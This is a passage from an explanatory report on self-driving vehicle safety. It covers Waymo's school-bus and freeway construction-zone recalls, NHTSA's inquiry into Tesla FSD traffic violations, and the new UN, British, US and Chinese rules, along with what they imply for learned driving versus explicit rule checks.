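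The arguments against writing a planner by hand are strong, but they are weaker against a separate check, which only has to confirm that the oncoming lane is clear for long enough, not decide whether the puddle is worth avoiding. Tesla's point about boundaries still applies, because a check needs its own description of the scene. If that description represents a cloud of steam as a solid object, the check will reject a good trajectory. Supporters of separate checks have to show that the crashes these checks prevent outweigh the unnecessary braking they cause.

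In Tesla's FSD (Supervised), the human driver does the checking. For Tesla's robotaxis, it is unclear what does.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

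The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

Two reasonable duties conflicted, and the car wrongly ranked getting out of the way above staying put for the bus. Waymo says the car no longer ranks them that way. The case therefore supports writing priorities down and testing them. It also shows that a change to prediction can upset a priority that had caused no known trouble before. Waymo doesn't disclose how it built either behaviour, so the case doesn't show whether a learned model or a written rule was at fault.

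Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. Police had issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

Incidents continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus coming the other way and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

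This time a person supplied the wrong fact. Asking a human operator would also help the car behind the stopped lorry, but as this case shows, it works only if the operator can see enough to answer correctly. Engineers could also make the car keep waiting if its own sensors contradict the operator's answer, though the NTSB's account doesn't cover what the car's sensors had detected.

Five vehicles besides the Waymo car passed the bus. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, has said the company is confident that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true on average, but a single software release can introduce the same unsafe behavior in thousands of cars at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers.

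The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB can only recommend changes. NHTSA, which can enforce changes, opened its own evaluation in October 2025.

### Waymo and the freeway construction zones

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones also involved priorities, but its explanation leaves more questions unanswered. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the history. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had added precautions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

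Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. To fix the first fault, engineers need to change the order of priority, but that makes no difference if the car doesn't recognise the closed lane.

The remedy covers both possibilities, because the new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more suitable priority. It also slows the car when it may be in one, which is sensible because this doesn't depend on a definite detection. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and the help that remote assistants can give.

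Waymo's recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. In late July, Holt (2026) reported on the return in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

Neither recall report mentions the validation layer that Waymo described in August 2026, so it is unknown whether the layer was running in these cars, whether it checked for closed lanes or school buses, or whether it relied on the same mistaken information. The incidents show that a company committed to separate checks can still put cars on the road that break simple rules, but they are not evidence that such checks fail.

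### Tesla and the red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Tesla cars using FSD. It covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, which include 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths.

| Alleged violation | Complaints | Company crash reports | Media reports |
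|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or misreading it | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints allege more than one kind of violation. In some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

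FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system on the industry's automation scale, meaning that the driver must always pay attention and is responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD gives the driver enough warning to step in. At 50 km/h, a driver warned one second before the car moves into the oncoming lane has about 14 metres in which to react. Like a fallback system, the driver may take over too late to help.

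The reports can't establish how often FSD breaks the law, because they don't include the distance driven, and they don't show why the violations happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter from December, asks Tesla for information on both. For each crash, NHTSA wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must show which signals and markings the software detected, whether they conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do and what information it gave the driver. If Tesla has this information, it could distinguish a car that misread a red light from one that identified the light correctly and drove through it. A rule against running red lights would help only if the car had identified the light correctly.

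NHTSA had received 62 complaints by the time of the letter. It later gave Tesla more time to answer some questions, most recently on 20 March 2026, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The investigation was then still at its preliminary stage, and NHTSA had not found a defect. A separate NHTSA investigation concerns FSD collisions in poor visibility.

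In October 2026, NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break an explicit traffic rule by exceeding speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as the petitioner's evidence and reports no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

Outsiders find it hard to judge Tesla's overall record. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe federal records with redactions that limit what the public can learn. The filings list a Tesla driver-assistance system as engaged in each crash, but that doesn't establish that the system caused any of them. In a June letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) called Tesla's safety statistics misleading, citing a Reuters investigation.

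These incidents don't show which company's design is better. Waymo's cars drive without a human driver, and its recall reports explain each fault. Tesla's reports come from far more cars, with drivers who may have prevented other violations. Even accurate violation rates would depend on sensors, maps, roads and training as well as on the choice between learned driving and written checks.

### The United Nations rules

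A United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). One of the two closely related texts is a global technical regulation, which countries put into effect through their own laws. China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed it together.

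The other, draft UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The UN notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It will take effect after six months, in late January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

Both texts leave the design to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises the main duties in the global one:

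- a safety management system, meaning organised procedures for finding and controlling risks
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system can drive safely
- monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road

The overall aim of the UN rules for driverless vehicles is evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must use tests to show that the system obeys traffic rules. Independent auditors must also examine how the manufacturer manages safety, and the car must record driving data.

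Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the January 2026 draft required the system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". That phrase needs as much interpretation as "large enough" in the German rule on following distance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase, taking national differences into account. They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or specify how the car is expected to behave.

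An older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, gives an example of a reference driver. Its guidance describes a driver who takes a fixed time to notice a vehicle cutting in and a fixed time to react, then brakes at a fixed rate. The automated car should avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided. The explicit driver model is part of the test, and manufacturers can design the car's software however they like.

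### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets almost the same standard. The government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also requires a vehicle to be able to travel legally, which it defines as having an "acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". A system can therefore meet this requirement even if it occasionally breaks a rule, and it doesn't need the kind of guarantee that supporters of formal verification offer. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

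In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it later finds a safety defect. NHTSA also orders companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it learned of some of the Tesla incidents through these reports. States write and enforce most traffic law, but breaking a state law can also be relevant to a federal recall, as in the school-bus case. Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for school buses, and a car that repeatedly fails to do so can have a federal safety defect, whatever kind of software caused the failure. US support for the global regulation doesn't by itself change these arrangements.

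China's industry ministry is preparing mandatory national standards for Level 3 systems, which need a driver ready to take over when asked, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within set areas or conditions. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says the standards will build on the global regulation and add technical detail. In June 2026, the draft was complete and going through approval, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026). The draft includes standardised test scenarios and minimum safety levels for different degrees of automation.

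### Lawful behaviour or explicit rules?

As described, none of these regimes requires a car's software to include explicit traffic rules. IAA Mobility calls the UN framework technology-neutral, the British Act concerns how the vehicle travels, and China's published plans cover safety levels and tests. A company could therefore seek approval for a single learned network if it had good enough evidence that the network drives safely and legally.

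Manufacturers that keep explicit rules out of the car will still have to write many of them into the tests that produce the evidence. To count school-bus violations, a tester must first define one, for example as moving past the bus while its stop arm is extended. The definition also needs exceptions, such as when a police officer waves the car through.

This may give hybrid systems an advantage, though not automatically. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars commit a certain serious violation less than once in 10 million miles. If it relied only on driving data, it would need about 30 million representative miles without a violation. Miles driven before a major software update count for less, because the update may have changed the cars' behaviour, as Waymo's August 2025 release did.

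Engineers could reuse more of the evidence for a small, stable check from one release to the next. They might prove that it always rejects a trajectory past an extended stop arm, provided the car has detected the arm. They would still have to show that the detection works and that the car has somewhere safe to wait. A check that is itself a large learned model, retrained with every release, would lose much of this advantage.
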